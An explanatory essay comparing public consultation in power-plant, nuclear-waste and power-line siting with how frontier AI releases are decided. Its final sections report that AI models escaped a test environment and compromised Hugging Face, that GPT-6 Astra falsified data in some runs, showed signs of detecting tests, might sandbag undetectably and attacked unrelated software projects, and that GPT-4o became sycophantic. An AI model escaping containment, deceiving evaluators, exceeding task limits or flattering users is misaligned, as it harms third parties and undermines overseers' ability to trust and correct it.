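The participants were all students, mostly young women studying psychology, and the projects were hypothetical. Liu and colleagues reply that the links between such judgements typically differ little between groups, even if the average ratings do. That may be right, but they also expect the links to change with the project. When people see a project as very risky, they probably give more weight to its risks and benefits and less to the process. Results for a wind park may therefore not apply to a high-voltage line, which people like less. Ruddat cites a telephone survey of 2,006 Germans in which more than half had no problem with a solar park 500 metres from home, 35 per cent would accept a wind farm there, and power lines were less accepted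 than either.

### Real and pretended consultation

Most developers who consult the public keep the final decision, so the joint board is unusual. In *It matters to be heard*, ter Mors and van Leeuwen (2023) tested something closer to ordinary practice. They asked 395 Dutch citizens to imagine that a developer planned a carbon capture project near their town. (Carbon capture means collecting carbon dioxide, for example from a factory, and using it or storing it underground.) They asked 240 people in the United Kingdom to imagine the same about an onshore wind project.

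Some participants read that residents could voice their opinion and that the developer considered it. Others read that residents could do so but the developer did not consider it, which the researchers call pseudo voice. The rest read that residents had no opportunity to speak. People who read about a genuine opportunity found the project more acceptable than either of the other groups did, because they thought the process fairer and trusted the developer more. Pseudo voice could be no better than giving residents no opportunity to speak.

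According to an article from Universiteit Leiden (2023), having a voice might help because it gives people a sense of control over the outcome and suggests that the decision-makers care about their concerns. A consultation has neither effect if the developer ignores it.

Having a voice made these projects more acceptable, but the joint board did not do the same for the wind park. The voice studies had different participants and larger samples, which may fully explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that people want the developer to listen to citizens but don't want citizens to run the project. That would agree with Liu and colleagues' guess about competence, though neither study tested it.

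Participants in these scenarios were also told outright whether the developer had considered what people said, whereas real residents have to infer this from what the developer does next. A company that listens carefully and then refuses a request can look the same as one that never listened, unless it explains its reasons.

### People who take no part themselves

Most people affected by a large project never speak at a meeting, so their trust has to depend on how they see the developer treat others. Terwel's Leiden dissertation, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), studied this with three experiments on "group voice", the chance for interest groups to give their opinion before a decision. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) published the experiments as an article.

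Forty students read about a board that would advise the Dutch government on whether to use carbon capture and storage. In one version the board heard both environmental organisations and industry, and in the other it heard neither. Students who read that the board had heard both groups rated the procedure fairer (5.26 versus 3.61 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the board more (4.71 versus 3.82). They gave these ratings before learning what the board had recommended. Once they knew, they were also more willing to accept its advice (5.62 versus 4.61), whether the board favoured or opposed the technology.

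The experiment was small, but the order of its questions makes the evidence stronger. The students rated their trust in the board before they knew its recommendation, so they can't have trusted it because they liked what it recommended. A survey of people who live beside a finished wind farm can't rule out that explanation, because they already know the outcome.

In another experiment, with 80 students, Terwel found that participants trusted the board less when it heard only environmental organisations, the side the public trusts more, than when it also heard industry. Students rated their trust in the board at 4.55 when it heard both sides, 3.72 when it heard only environmental organisations, and 3.52 when it heard only industry. They rated the fairness of the balanced procedure at 4.82 and that of either one-sided procedure at about 3. A developer that consults only its allies, or only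 its loudest critics, may gain little trust from everyone else.

Terwel's last experiment tested whether the effect of consulting the public depends on what people know about carbon storage. The board now consulted environmental organisations and industry in every version, and in some it also consulted a sample of the Dutch population, which did not include the participants. Half of the 83 students first read a text about carbon storage, and the rest read one about the Dutch climate. Among those who had read about carbon storage, consulting the public raised trust in the board from 4.18 to 5.26. Among the others it made almost no difference, with ratings of 4.98 and 5.10.

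The uninformed students therefore trusted the board fairly well whether or not it had involved the public, and the informed students who read that it had left the public out trusted it least. Terwel suggests that learning about an issue makes people more aware of its complexity and of the need for a proper procedure. If so, a developer that explains its technology well but does not consult anyone could end up with less trust than one that says nothing. A study of 83 students is limited evidence for this, but the possibility should worry companies that see informing the public as a safe substitute for consulting it.

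In these experiments, Terwel measured acceptance by asking students how far they would respect and accept the board's advice, not whether they thought carbon storage was a good thing. This is closer to legitimacy than to acceptability, which may be why the procedure had such a clear effect. The board also had nothing to gain from its advice, whereas people know that a developer usually wants a particular answer.

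### Fairness, trust and acceptability compared

The effect on perceived fairness is the best established. In experiments on wind, carbon storage and university timetables, students and other citizens saw a process as fairer when it offered a real chance to be heard or to influence the decision. This is unsurprising, because people who read that a board heard both sides have more or less read that the procedure was fair. Terwel used the fairness ratings mainly to check that students had taken in the description. The more useful result is that the scope of the influence matters, so a consultation limited to details will probably look less fair than one that begins while the main choices are still open.

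The experiments' results on trust are also consistent, though the evidence is thinner. Giving people or interest groups a genuine voice increased trust in a developer in ter Mors and van Leeuwen's scenarios, and trust in an advisory board in Terwel's. Participants had only just read about these organisations, so a company with a history of siting fights would probably gain less trust.

The effect of a fair process on acceptability is much less certain. Acceptability rose in both of ter Mors and van Leeuwen's experiments but in only one of Liu and colleagues' three. Among the American wind farm neighbours, a fair process was linked to liking the project. Each point of fairness went with 0.25 points more liking on a five-point scale, but this fell to 0.14 once Firestone and colleagues took account of the view, the look and the sound of the turbines. People may still find a project ugly even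 when the developer has run the process well.

Research on government suggests the same. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined 69 samples totalling 50,814 respondents and found an average correlation of 0.43 between thinking that public authorities decide fairly and having a good opinion of them or their decisions. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.43, differences in perceived fairness account for about 18 per cent of the differences in opinion. The correlation was 0.51 for opinions of political institutions or the system as a whole, and 0.40 for opinions of particular plans, laws and decisions. Perceived fairness therefore seems to be tied more closely to people's view of the decision-maker than to their view of its decisions.

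The correlation was also nearly the same for real situations (0.43) and invented ones (0.43), which is mildly reassuring about the use of scenarios. The averages still need caution, because results varied enormously between studies and Gulevich and colleagues found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. They also excluded private companies. Here too, causation could run the other way, since people who like a government may be inclined to think it fair.

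So a utility that opens up its planning early has good reason to expect people to think the process fairer, and some reason to expect them to trust the utility more. Their opinion of the power line is much harder to predict, and probably depends mostly on the line itself.

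## Consultation and consent in siting: what worked and what failed

The people in these experiments judged invented projects. Some real utilities began to open up their planning around 1970, and two of the earliest, Northern States Power in Minnesota and Northeast Utilities in New England, got opposite results. Ducsik's collection has a chapter on each. The chapter titles call both efforts "pioneering", but describe Northern States Power's as successful and Northeast Utilities' as unsuccessful.

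### Two utilities in 1970

In January 1970 Northern States Power, which had been winning its siting fights but damaging its reputation in the process, set up an advisory task force for a new coal plant. Its members included state environmental officials, representatives of citizens' groups and some of the company's regular critics. The company had already decided what kind of plant it wanted and narrowed the possible sites to four, and it asked the task force to recommend one.

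Besides ranking four sites, the members wrote their own criteria and asked for information about siting methods and electricity planning, according to GAO. They were suspicious enough to move their meetings from the company's offices to a neutral location. The state officials eventually left, partly because they would later have to review the company's plans as regulators and partly because they disliked the other members' criticism. They worked on a separate recommendation.

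The state officials recommended the site that the company preferred, while the citizens chose another and asked for strict environmental safeguards. The company decided that the citizens had the better arguments and built the plant at their site with their safeguards. There was little controversy, and company officials said they finished the plant "on time and under budget, the first in a long time".

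The task force members were only somewhat satisfied. They would have liked to start earlier, have more time and discuss more than the choice of site. Some worried that company officials could sway citizens who got to know them personally, and that the members hadn't learned enough from a short study to negotiate with people who knew far more.

A month after Northern States Power began, a newspaper in western Massachusetts ran the headline "Land Grab by Utilities". Northeast Utilities wanted to build the world's largest pumped-storage plant, which would pump water uphill when there was electricity to spare and let it run down through turbines when demand peaked. The company was considering two sites, one around Sheffield, Massachusetts, and the other at Canaan Mountain, just over the border in Connecticut. It promised not to negotiate with landowners until it had chosen a site. Naming both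 sites was fairly open by the standards of the time, since most utilities would have announced only one.

The Berkshire Edge's *Big bad things that didn't happen*, a local history told largely by opponents, quotes Starling Childs, who now leads the group formed to fight the plan. Childs says the company named two sites to split the opposition and tempt one town or the other into supporting it. The elected leaders of one small town liked the idea of lower property taxes, but residents of both states formed a single group because they expected the company to play them off against each other. The company also hurt its own case at one meeting by showing a film in which an explosion blew away about a third of a green mountain while a narrator boasted that Northeast Utilities got things done.

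By early 1971 the company's report comparing the sites was behind schedule, but its managers were already convinced that they should choose Canaan Mountain. The rock at the Massachusetts site proved unsuitable for the huge cavern the turbines needed. The Connecticut plan then faded away over several years.

Both companies had decided what kind of plant to build before they asked anyone about sites, so this can't explain why the results differed. A more likely reason is that Northern States Power's critics set the criteria, obtained the company's information and changed the outcome. Northeast Utilities offered two sites, but its own managers compared them and had a favourite before they finished, so the offer could look like a trick rather than a choice.

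The projects were also very different. The reservoirs would have drowned most of Sheffield south of the village, including a rare wetland, and it is hard to imagine a committee making this popular. The consultation failed to win trust, but the plant would probably have been cancelled even if it had succeeded. Demand for power slowed in 1971, the estimated cost rose from $185 million to more than $300 million by 1972, and the oil embargo of 1973 brought on a recession. William Morrill, the opponents' first director, says that environmental groups delayed the plant but "can't take credit for stopping it".

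### What other early attempts changed

Northern States Power's success was not typical of the earliest attempts. GAO found eight open planning processes that companies or their engineers had started. The two from the 1960s had basically unsatisfactory results, but participants were generally satisfied with the two that began in the early 1970s and the four that began after 1975. Perhaps companies were learning. But by 1981 they had completed only one power plant and some transmission facilities, so most participants were satisfied with a process whose outcome was still unknown.

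A good example is Pennsylvania Power and Light, which in 1977 set up a committee of citizens and officials to review its search for a coal plant site. The committee noticed that the analysis of pipeline and power line routes broke the company's own environmental limits. The company agreed and had its consultants revise the study. By December the search had produced four final sites. Growth in electricity demand then slowed and the company deferred the plant, so the process was never tested on people living near a chosen site.

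The company recorded spending $11,720 on meetings, $440 on books and mailing, and $86,000 on changes to the siting study, which cost $450,000 in all. Including staff time, the process cost less than $150,000. That is trivial compared with the cost of a power plant, but company representatives stressed that the process took a lot of lead time and that someone could still object in court.

The case of a rural electric cooperative in Kentucky is better evidence that asking early can change a plan. In 1978 the cooperative invited state and federal regulators to visit all five of its candidate sites for a coal plant. The regulators found problems with each and advised it to look for a site that avoided flood plains and prime farmland. The cooperative found a sixth site and chose it after holding public meetings near the candidate sites. Licensing went smoothly, and a state environmental official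 told GAO that his agency had been in the unusual position of testifying for a utility. The regulators contributed more than the public did, since they would reportedly have raised most of the public's points themselves.

In Utah, a state task force had to find a new site for a very large coal plant, the Intermountain Power Project, after changes to the Clean Air Act ruled out the original one. It held open meetings, compared 13 sites and named two acceptable ones within two months. But it did not discuss whether the state needed the plant, and no one studied how the plant would affect nearby towns until after the task force had chosen. Those towns therefore had little information when they negotiated for help with the effects. Opponents filed lawsuits, but the suits did not put the project behind schedule.

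Open planning spread for a while. An article in Public Utilities Fortnightly recalls that Florida Power & Light used advisory groups to help choose routes for power lines in the 1980s and early 1990s. Kansas City Power & Light held an open house on electric and magnetic fields that drew more than 1,000 people, and staff looked after visitors' children. The article's plea to "bring it back" suggests that the practice didn't last everywhere.

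### The Facility Siting Credo

By 1990 researchers had enough cases to try to write down what worked. A national workshop that year for academics and officials with experience of siting disputes led to 14 guidelines. Kunreuther, Susskind and Aarts (1991) published them as *The Facility Siting Credo*, a pamphlet for anyone trying to build a facility that a region needs but no neighbourhood wants, such as a landfill, prison or power plant.

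Several of the guidelines reverse decide-announce-defend. Under them, the developer should involve all affected groups at every stage, let them review the criteria for choosing a site, and seek consensus. It should get agreement that the status quo is unacceptable before proposing a solution. It should also keep several sites under consideration until the end, because people resent their area being the only candidate and because a developer with only one possible site is in a weak bargaining position.

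Under other guidelines, the developer should guarantee strict safety standards, compensate for any harm it can't prevent, leave the host community better off, and put in writing what will happen if something goes wrong. In Idaho, for example, a company was able to turn two abandoned missile silos into waste facilities because the state had the power to shut them down if the risks proved too high.

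The pamphlet also recommends looking for volunteer communities, and even letting them compete. The Canadian province of Alberta offered its communities the chance to host a hazardous waste plant, and at one stage more than six were interested. In the town that won, 79 per cent of voters were in favour, and a losing community took out a newspaper advertisement saying it should have been chosen. Payments to volunteers may look like bribes, so the pamphlet says the developer must first establish openly that the facility is needed, that the site will be safe, and that the benefits will reach everyone in the community.

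These are success stories picked to illustrate advice, and some of the advice depends on circumstances. In Blainville, Quebec, a developer applied for permits in two places at once, and the pamphlet credits this with keeping residents from feeling singled out. Northeast Utilities also named two places at once, but doing so united them against the company.

Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993) tested the guidelines more systematically in *Siting Noxious Facilities*. They used a questionnaire based on the guidelines to survey people involved in 29 attempts, some successful and some not, to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. They determined the outcomes independently of the answers, then looked at which guidelines were associated with success.

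Trust between the developer and the host community was important to successful siting. Success was most likely when the community thought the design was appropriate and met its needs. Public participation also mattered, particularly when it encouraged people to see the facility as the best way to meet those needs. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that a volunteer process held promise because it could meet several of these conditions together.

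One weakness of this design is that respondents already knew how their case had ended. As with the neighbours of American wind farms, the outcome may have affected how they remembered the developer, so trust may be a result of success as well as a cause. Determining the outcomes independently stops respondents from calling a failure a success, but it can't correct their memories. There were also only about two cases for each guideline, and a developer that follows one guideline probably follows others, so the ranking of the guidelines is very uncertain.

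### Consent and nuclear waste

Even good consultation leaves the developer free to go ahead without people's agreement. Nuclear waste is the best test of requiring their consent, because several countries have been seeking a deep repository for permanently burying spent reactor fuel, and they have given the people nearby very different powers to refuse.

In 1982 the US Congress directed the Department of Energy to study several possible sites for nuclear waste, but in 1987, as costs and political resistance grew, it ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada had not volunteered. It had a right to object and did so in 2002, when the president approved the site, but Congress could override the objection by a simple majority in each house and did so within months. Congress had also offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the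 state gave up its right to object. Nevada never accepted, and it kept fighting the project in court and in Congress until the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010.

The attempt cost more than $13 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo*. A presidential commission then recommended letting affected communities say no and making any deal legally enforceable. The Department of Energy published plans for consent-based siting in 2017 and 2023 and paid 12 groups to study the idea, but it still has no site.

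Under a 1987 law, Finland's government can't approve a nuclear facility in principle unless the local council agrees. Posiva, a company owned by the Finnish nuclear power producers, studied four places in detail and proposed Eurajoki, which already had reactors. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. The government approved the project in principle that December, and parliament confirmed the decision in 2001. After that, the council could comment on licences but not block them. Eurajoki therefore gave its irreversible consent about 15 years before Posiva received a construction licence, when much of the safety case was still unwritten.

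Sweden began seeking volunteers after test drilling in the 1970s and 1980s met protests. In 1992 the reactor owners' waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in the country to ask who would allow a preliminary study. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed. After the studies they held referendums, in 1995 and 1997, and both voted no. SKB left and concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. It investigated two of them and in 2009 chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Östhammar's council kept its veto until a late stage and voted yes only in 2020, when it could read the regulator's assessment. Swedish law lets the government override a municipality's veto if the national need is great enough and there is no better site elsewhere, but the government never had to use this power.

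Canada's nuclear power producers set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization under a federal law. In 2010 it invited communities to consider hosting a repository for used nuclear fuel, and 22 came forward. They could withdraw at any time until they signed a hosting agreement. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. Voters in South Bruce said yes by a margin of 78 votes, but the local First Nation had not yet decided. The organisation chose the other area in November 2024, after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue.

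| Country | Who could refuse, and until when | Payments | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nevada, until Congress overrode it in 2002 | Yearly sums if Nevada gave up its objection, which it declined | No site |
| Finland | The municipal council, until the decision in principle of 2000 | Property tax, and a deal in which Posiva leased a manor house from the municipality | Operating licence granted, final inspection still to come |
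| Sweden | The municipal council, until the government's approval in 2022 | Investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, shared between the two finalists | Under construction |
| Canada | The township, until the hosting agreement of 2024; the First Nation has a further assessment of its own | About C$170 million to Ignace over some 80 years | Federal approval still to come |

Finland is the furthest ahead in building a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that the government granted Posiva its operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began on the site. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. But the radiation safety authority must inspect the facility before it can open, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule, according to World Nuclear News'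 *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start of burials. The same article says that work at Forsmark, in Sweden, began in January 2025 and that the United States has about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel with no permanent repository.

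Seeking consent was slow. Sweden took 30 years to get from SKB's letter to municipalities to the government's approval of a repository. Congress tried a faster route in 1987 by limiting the search to Yucca Mountain without Nevada's consent, but nearly 40 years later the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel.

The power to refuse a project can make people more willing to listen, because listening doesn't commit them to accepting it. In Sweden, the refusals by Storuman and Malå probably helped by showing other municipalities that a refusal would be respected. Östhammar could then let SKB drill without fearing that it had already agreed to the repository. In Nevada, any cooperation with the studies brought the state closer to a decision that Congress could impose.

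The payments also had different purposes. Nevada's money depended on the state giving up its objection, which made it look like compensation for a harm. In Sweden, the waste company and the reactor owners agreed on the investments before announcing the site. About three quarters of the value was to go to the finalist municipality that didn't get the repository, which makes it hard to call the investments a bribe.

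*A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) argues that Sweden and Finland could adjust their searches over the decades partly because the nuclear utilities, not the governments, were responsible for finding a site. A company has much less power over a town than a national government does and can't overrule local policy, so it has to negotiate. The paper therefore recommends that communities always have a veto, and that the search start again if none agrees.

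This also fits Canada, where the waste producers' organisation ran the search. But the US government opened one deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which takes waste from weapons production. Opening it took decades of negotiation with the state, and the nearby town of Carlsbad wanted the jobs. So a government can also find a willing host if it negotiates.

The contrast also doesn't prove that a veto is enough. Residents of Eurajoki and Östhammar already lived beside reactors and knew the industry as an employer and a taxpayer. *Public perspectives on the design of fusion energy facilities* (2025) notes that many nuclear plants have become a desired and central part of their communities, despite the industry's long record of failing to consult its neighbours. Malå and Storuman, which had no such history, refused under the same Swedish process. Ignace is the important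 exception, because it has never had a reactor.

Someone must also decide whose consent is required, since a veto protects the people who hold it. The Canadian site is roughly 40 km from Ignace and outside the township's boundaries. A neighbouring First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation said its vote was an agreement to continue with detailed studies, not an approval of the project.

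### German power lines

Unlike a repository, which needs one willing community, a power line has to cross dozens. If each had a veto, a single refusal could stop or divert the line. Germany therefore relies on consultation for new lines, and has had a lot of trouble with it.

The country needs the lines because much of its wind power comes from the north and many of its large users are in the south. A 2009 law listed 22 urgent high-voltage connections totalling 1,876 km, and later plans brought the total of new or upgraded lines to about 7,000 km. By September 2015 only 558 km were in operation. Complicated licensing, poor coordination between levels of government and local protests all contributed to the delay. All the most disputed lines on the 2009 list fell behind schedule.

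The protesters' demands differed by region. Some asked the grid company to bury the line where it passed their village. Others wanted the whole route underground, with different technology. Along one route from eastern Germany to Bavaria, most opponents wanted no line at all. A grid company can often reach an agreement with people who want a short stretch of cable buried, but it can't cancel a line that parliament has declared necessary, so people on that route had almost nothing to discuss in a local consultation.

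This mismatch also appears in the official consultations. Radtke quotes a study of the comments that private citizens sent in when the authorities were planning how much new grid the country needed. Most objected to expanding the grid at all or to a particular line. The study found that the citizens' concerns were "for the most part irrelevant to the respective procedural step".

Informal talks can help with some of these problems. One study in Radtke's review reports that early talks let the parties prepare many topics that would otherwise have come up only in the formal regional procedure. But several others found that participation doesn't make people more accepting or more willing to compromise if they doubt that a power line is necessary. Grid companies usually ran the process from the top down, and discussing where the pylons go doesn't address the concerns of someone who thinks the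 line will mainly keep coal plants in business.

Protest sometimes changed plans when consultation had not. SuedLink, the longest of the new lines, was supposed to run overhead from the north to Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg and be finished by 2022. After years of opposition, including from the Bavarian government, parliament decided in 2015 that SuedLink and similar lines should go mostly underground. The grid companies had to plan the route again, and they now expect to finish the line in 2028 at the earliest. Residents who had found the official consultation useless could reasonably conclude that protesting worked better.

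### When participation fails

Of the 129 studies in Radtke's review, 26 found that participation had positive effects, 21 found negative effects and 41 found both. In the other 41, the effect was unclear or the study did not identify one. The results also varied with how much the public was involved, on the scale from information to empowerment.

| Level | Positive | Negative | Mixed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
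| Information | 4 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Consultation | 10 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| Involvement | 3 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only informing people did worst, with three negative results for every positive one. Consultation came out about even. Involvement and empowerment look better, but involvement had only four clear results and empowerment had one, too few to rely on. These are counts of studies, so a large survey counts the same as a single case study, and the studies measured different effects. Researchers also tend to study conflicts, which may make participation look worse than it usually is.

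According to the review, one common reason participation goes wrong is that it comes late. Several studies describe people who got their say only after planners had made the main decisions, and in some cases planners offered it only because protests had already begun. The public shares some of the responsibility. People tend to ask for a say towards the end of planning, when the project has become real to them but little is left to decide. At the beginning, when they could change a great deal, there may be no mapped route to prompt them to attend a meeting. Early talks can also frustrate those who do attend, because the developer can't yet answer their questions. Radtke still considers early participation better than later appeasement, and the only way to build trust.

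Participation also fails when it can't change anything. Citizens in several studies gave their views and then found that the framework for the decision was fixed. They generally rejected what the literature calls "alibi participation", a process held so that the developer can claim to have consulted people. Radtke warns that this can do more harm than no participation at all. In ter Mors and van Leeuwen's experiments, pretended consultation was merely no better than none, but the participants had only read about it and had not spent time taking part. A developer can cause the same disappointment without bad faith if it lets people expect more influence than it can give them.

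Even an early and open process can fail if the powerful dominate it. Companies and associations have paid staff, lawyers and experts, while citizens' groups rely on volunteers who must read the same documents after work. In one study, the organisers favoured participants from big cities over people from the countryside. In another, several villages had an equal say although the project would affect some much more than others. This can be unfair, because villages that can hardly see the turbines can outvote the one nearest to them.

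Northern States Power avoided the worst of these failures. It brought in its critics before it chose a site, let them change the choice, and gave them the information they asked for, though they still felt outmatched by its experts. But Radtke points out that while bad participation can turn people against a project, good participation won't necessarily win them over. People may refuse to accept a project without a fair process, and still reject it after one if they dislike the project.

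Fixing a flaw in the process may therefore remove one cause of opposition without creating any support. If residents oppose a line because the company kept the route secret, publishing the possible routes early could be enough to satisfy them. If they also think the country doesn't need the line, they will still oppose it, even when they are better informed. Some of the studies in the review found that people who learned more about a project's drawbacks accepted it less. Radtke repeats the advice of two of these studies that acceptance should not be the goal of participation.

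## How frontier AI releases are decided, announced and defended

Most frontier models run on their developers' own computers, so the developers can change or withdraw them after launch. AI companies may therefore be able to decide in private and correct their mistakes later, which utilities rarely could because a power line stays where it is built. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a good release to follow from start to finish because the company published a lot about the weeks before the launch.

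### From training to launch

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In July 2026, other OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened security and slowed work on new models, including Astra. It explained the delays in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

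| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Determined that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework |
| 18 August | Explained the pause publicly and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new security rules |
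| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying users within days, and published the system card |
| 9, 22 and 29 September | Revised the system card |

OpenAI also told the US government about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of hacking risks. The public had about four weeks' warning that a powerful model was coming. But OpenAI did not ask in either post for comments on whether or how to release it. By 1 September it had judged the safeguards sufficient, and it did not publish most of the test results until launch day.

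OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to severe harm. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it needs such safeguards even during development.

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and deliberately gave it no hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release.

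Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating, which is some evidence that it takes its thresholds seriously, though a strict rating also promotes the model as powerful.

An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, and a committee of the board oversees it. Users and other affected people take no part in the process. In August, while Astra was awaiting release, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands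 AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents.

Besides Irregular, the outsiders who saw Astra before the launch included the UK government's AI Security Institute, specialists in biological risk, and four companies that tried to get around the safeguards. But they had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but in many of the tests it showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

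OpenAI came closest to GAO's idea of open planning at a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, who helped it think about risks from models more capable than Astra. The workshop took place before any such model was ready for release, but only people OpenAI invited could attend.

### The system card as a public justification

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports test results and argues that it was right to release the model. It condensed the argument into a *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day. Most of the overview's seven points describe improvements or new protections, but in the fifth OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In the full card, OpenAI says that if Astra deliberately did badly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

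The card also contains unwelcome findings from outsiders, which a company that only wanted to defend its decision could have left out. When the UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, the model sometimes attacked unrelated open-source software projects. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

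But readers can't check every step of the argument. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found a recurring sequence. The company reduces its internal tests to scores and labels, ties them to its own safety policy, supports them with selected tables and outside assessments, and concludes that release is acceptable.

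Samadi thinks the best documents let an outsider follow the reasoning from test to decision. Anthropic, for example, explained that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 giving a dangerous level of help with weapons, so it applied stronger protections as a precaution. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, which rated the model's overall risk as "medium", is a weaker example because people may remember the label and forget which tests produced it. Samadi's comparison is one person's reading of a few documents, so it is more useful as a guide to reading system cards than as a measure of their quality.

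By this standard, Astra's card does well on the first steps. A reader can see what the Critical level means and which tests led OpenAI to apply it. The last step, from safeguards to release, is harder to follow. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, but OpenAI doesn't say what percentage would have been too low. The section on safeguards summarises an internal report that includes details attackers could use, which is a good reason for OpenAI to keep those details secret. A utility choosing a route for a power line seldom has such a reason.

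Companies also revise these cards after launch. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended. It added a warning that a test with no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. Anthropic also revised its card for Claude Fable 5 after changing a safeguard, and noted this in a list of changes. It is good that companies correct these documents openly, but anyone who relied on the launch-day version did so without the corrections.

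Publishing such documents is becoming a legal duty. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model to the public. Like the American environmental laws of around 1970, it requires a company to explain its plan but lets the company decide what to do.

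*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the use of system cards is still uneven across the industry. It also notes that most risk management standards include communication and consultation throughout the process. A system card published at launch provides some of the communication, but it comes too late for consultation on the release.

### When a release becomes costly to reverse

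Like a utility that has chosen a site, OpenAI was committed to Astra well before the announcement. Its largest commitment was probably the training run. By the time the company knew how good Astra was at hacking, it had spent most of the money for training, and selling access was the obvious way to earn it back. Pausing was also expensive. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

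Changing course first becomes expensive when the company decides to train the model, long before the public sees a system card. After that, the company can still cheaply change who gets access, which requests the model refuses and how it talks to people. Most of these are what the Groningen psychologists called minor aspects, and the students they studied saw influence over minor aspects alone as less fair.

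The launch is the second such point. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within about a day, but by then customers may have built their work around it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is harder to undo because anyone can copy them. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*.

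OpenAI has not published Astra's weights, so it can still switch the model off. But the release can have permanent effects, because OpenAI can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with Astra's help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Three of OpenAI's decisions from 2025 show how fast a company can change course after a launch. The first was to update GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a rollout on 24 and 25 April. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it went ahead with the release.

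Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised bad ideas, some of them dangerous. On 27 April, Altman admitted that the model had become too sycophantic, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had been wrong to launch the update. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, and to let some users volunteer to test models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had said little about this one beforehand.

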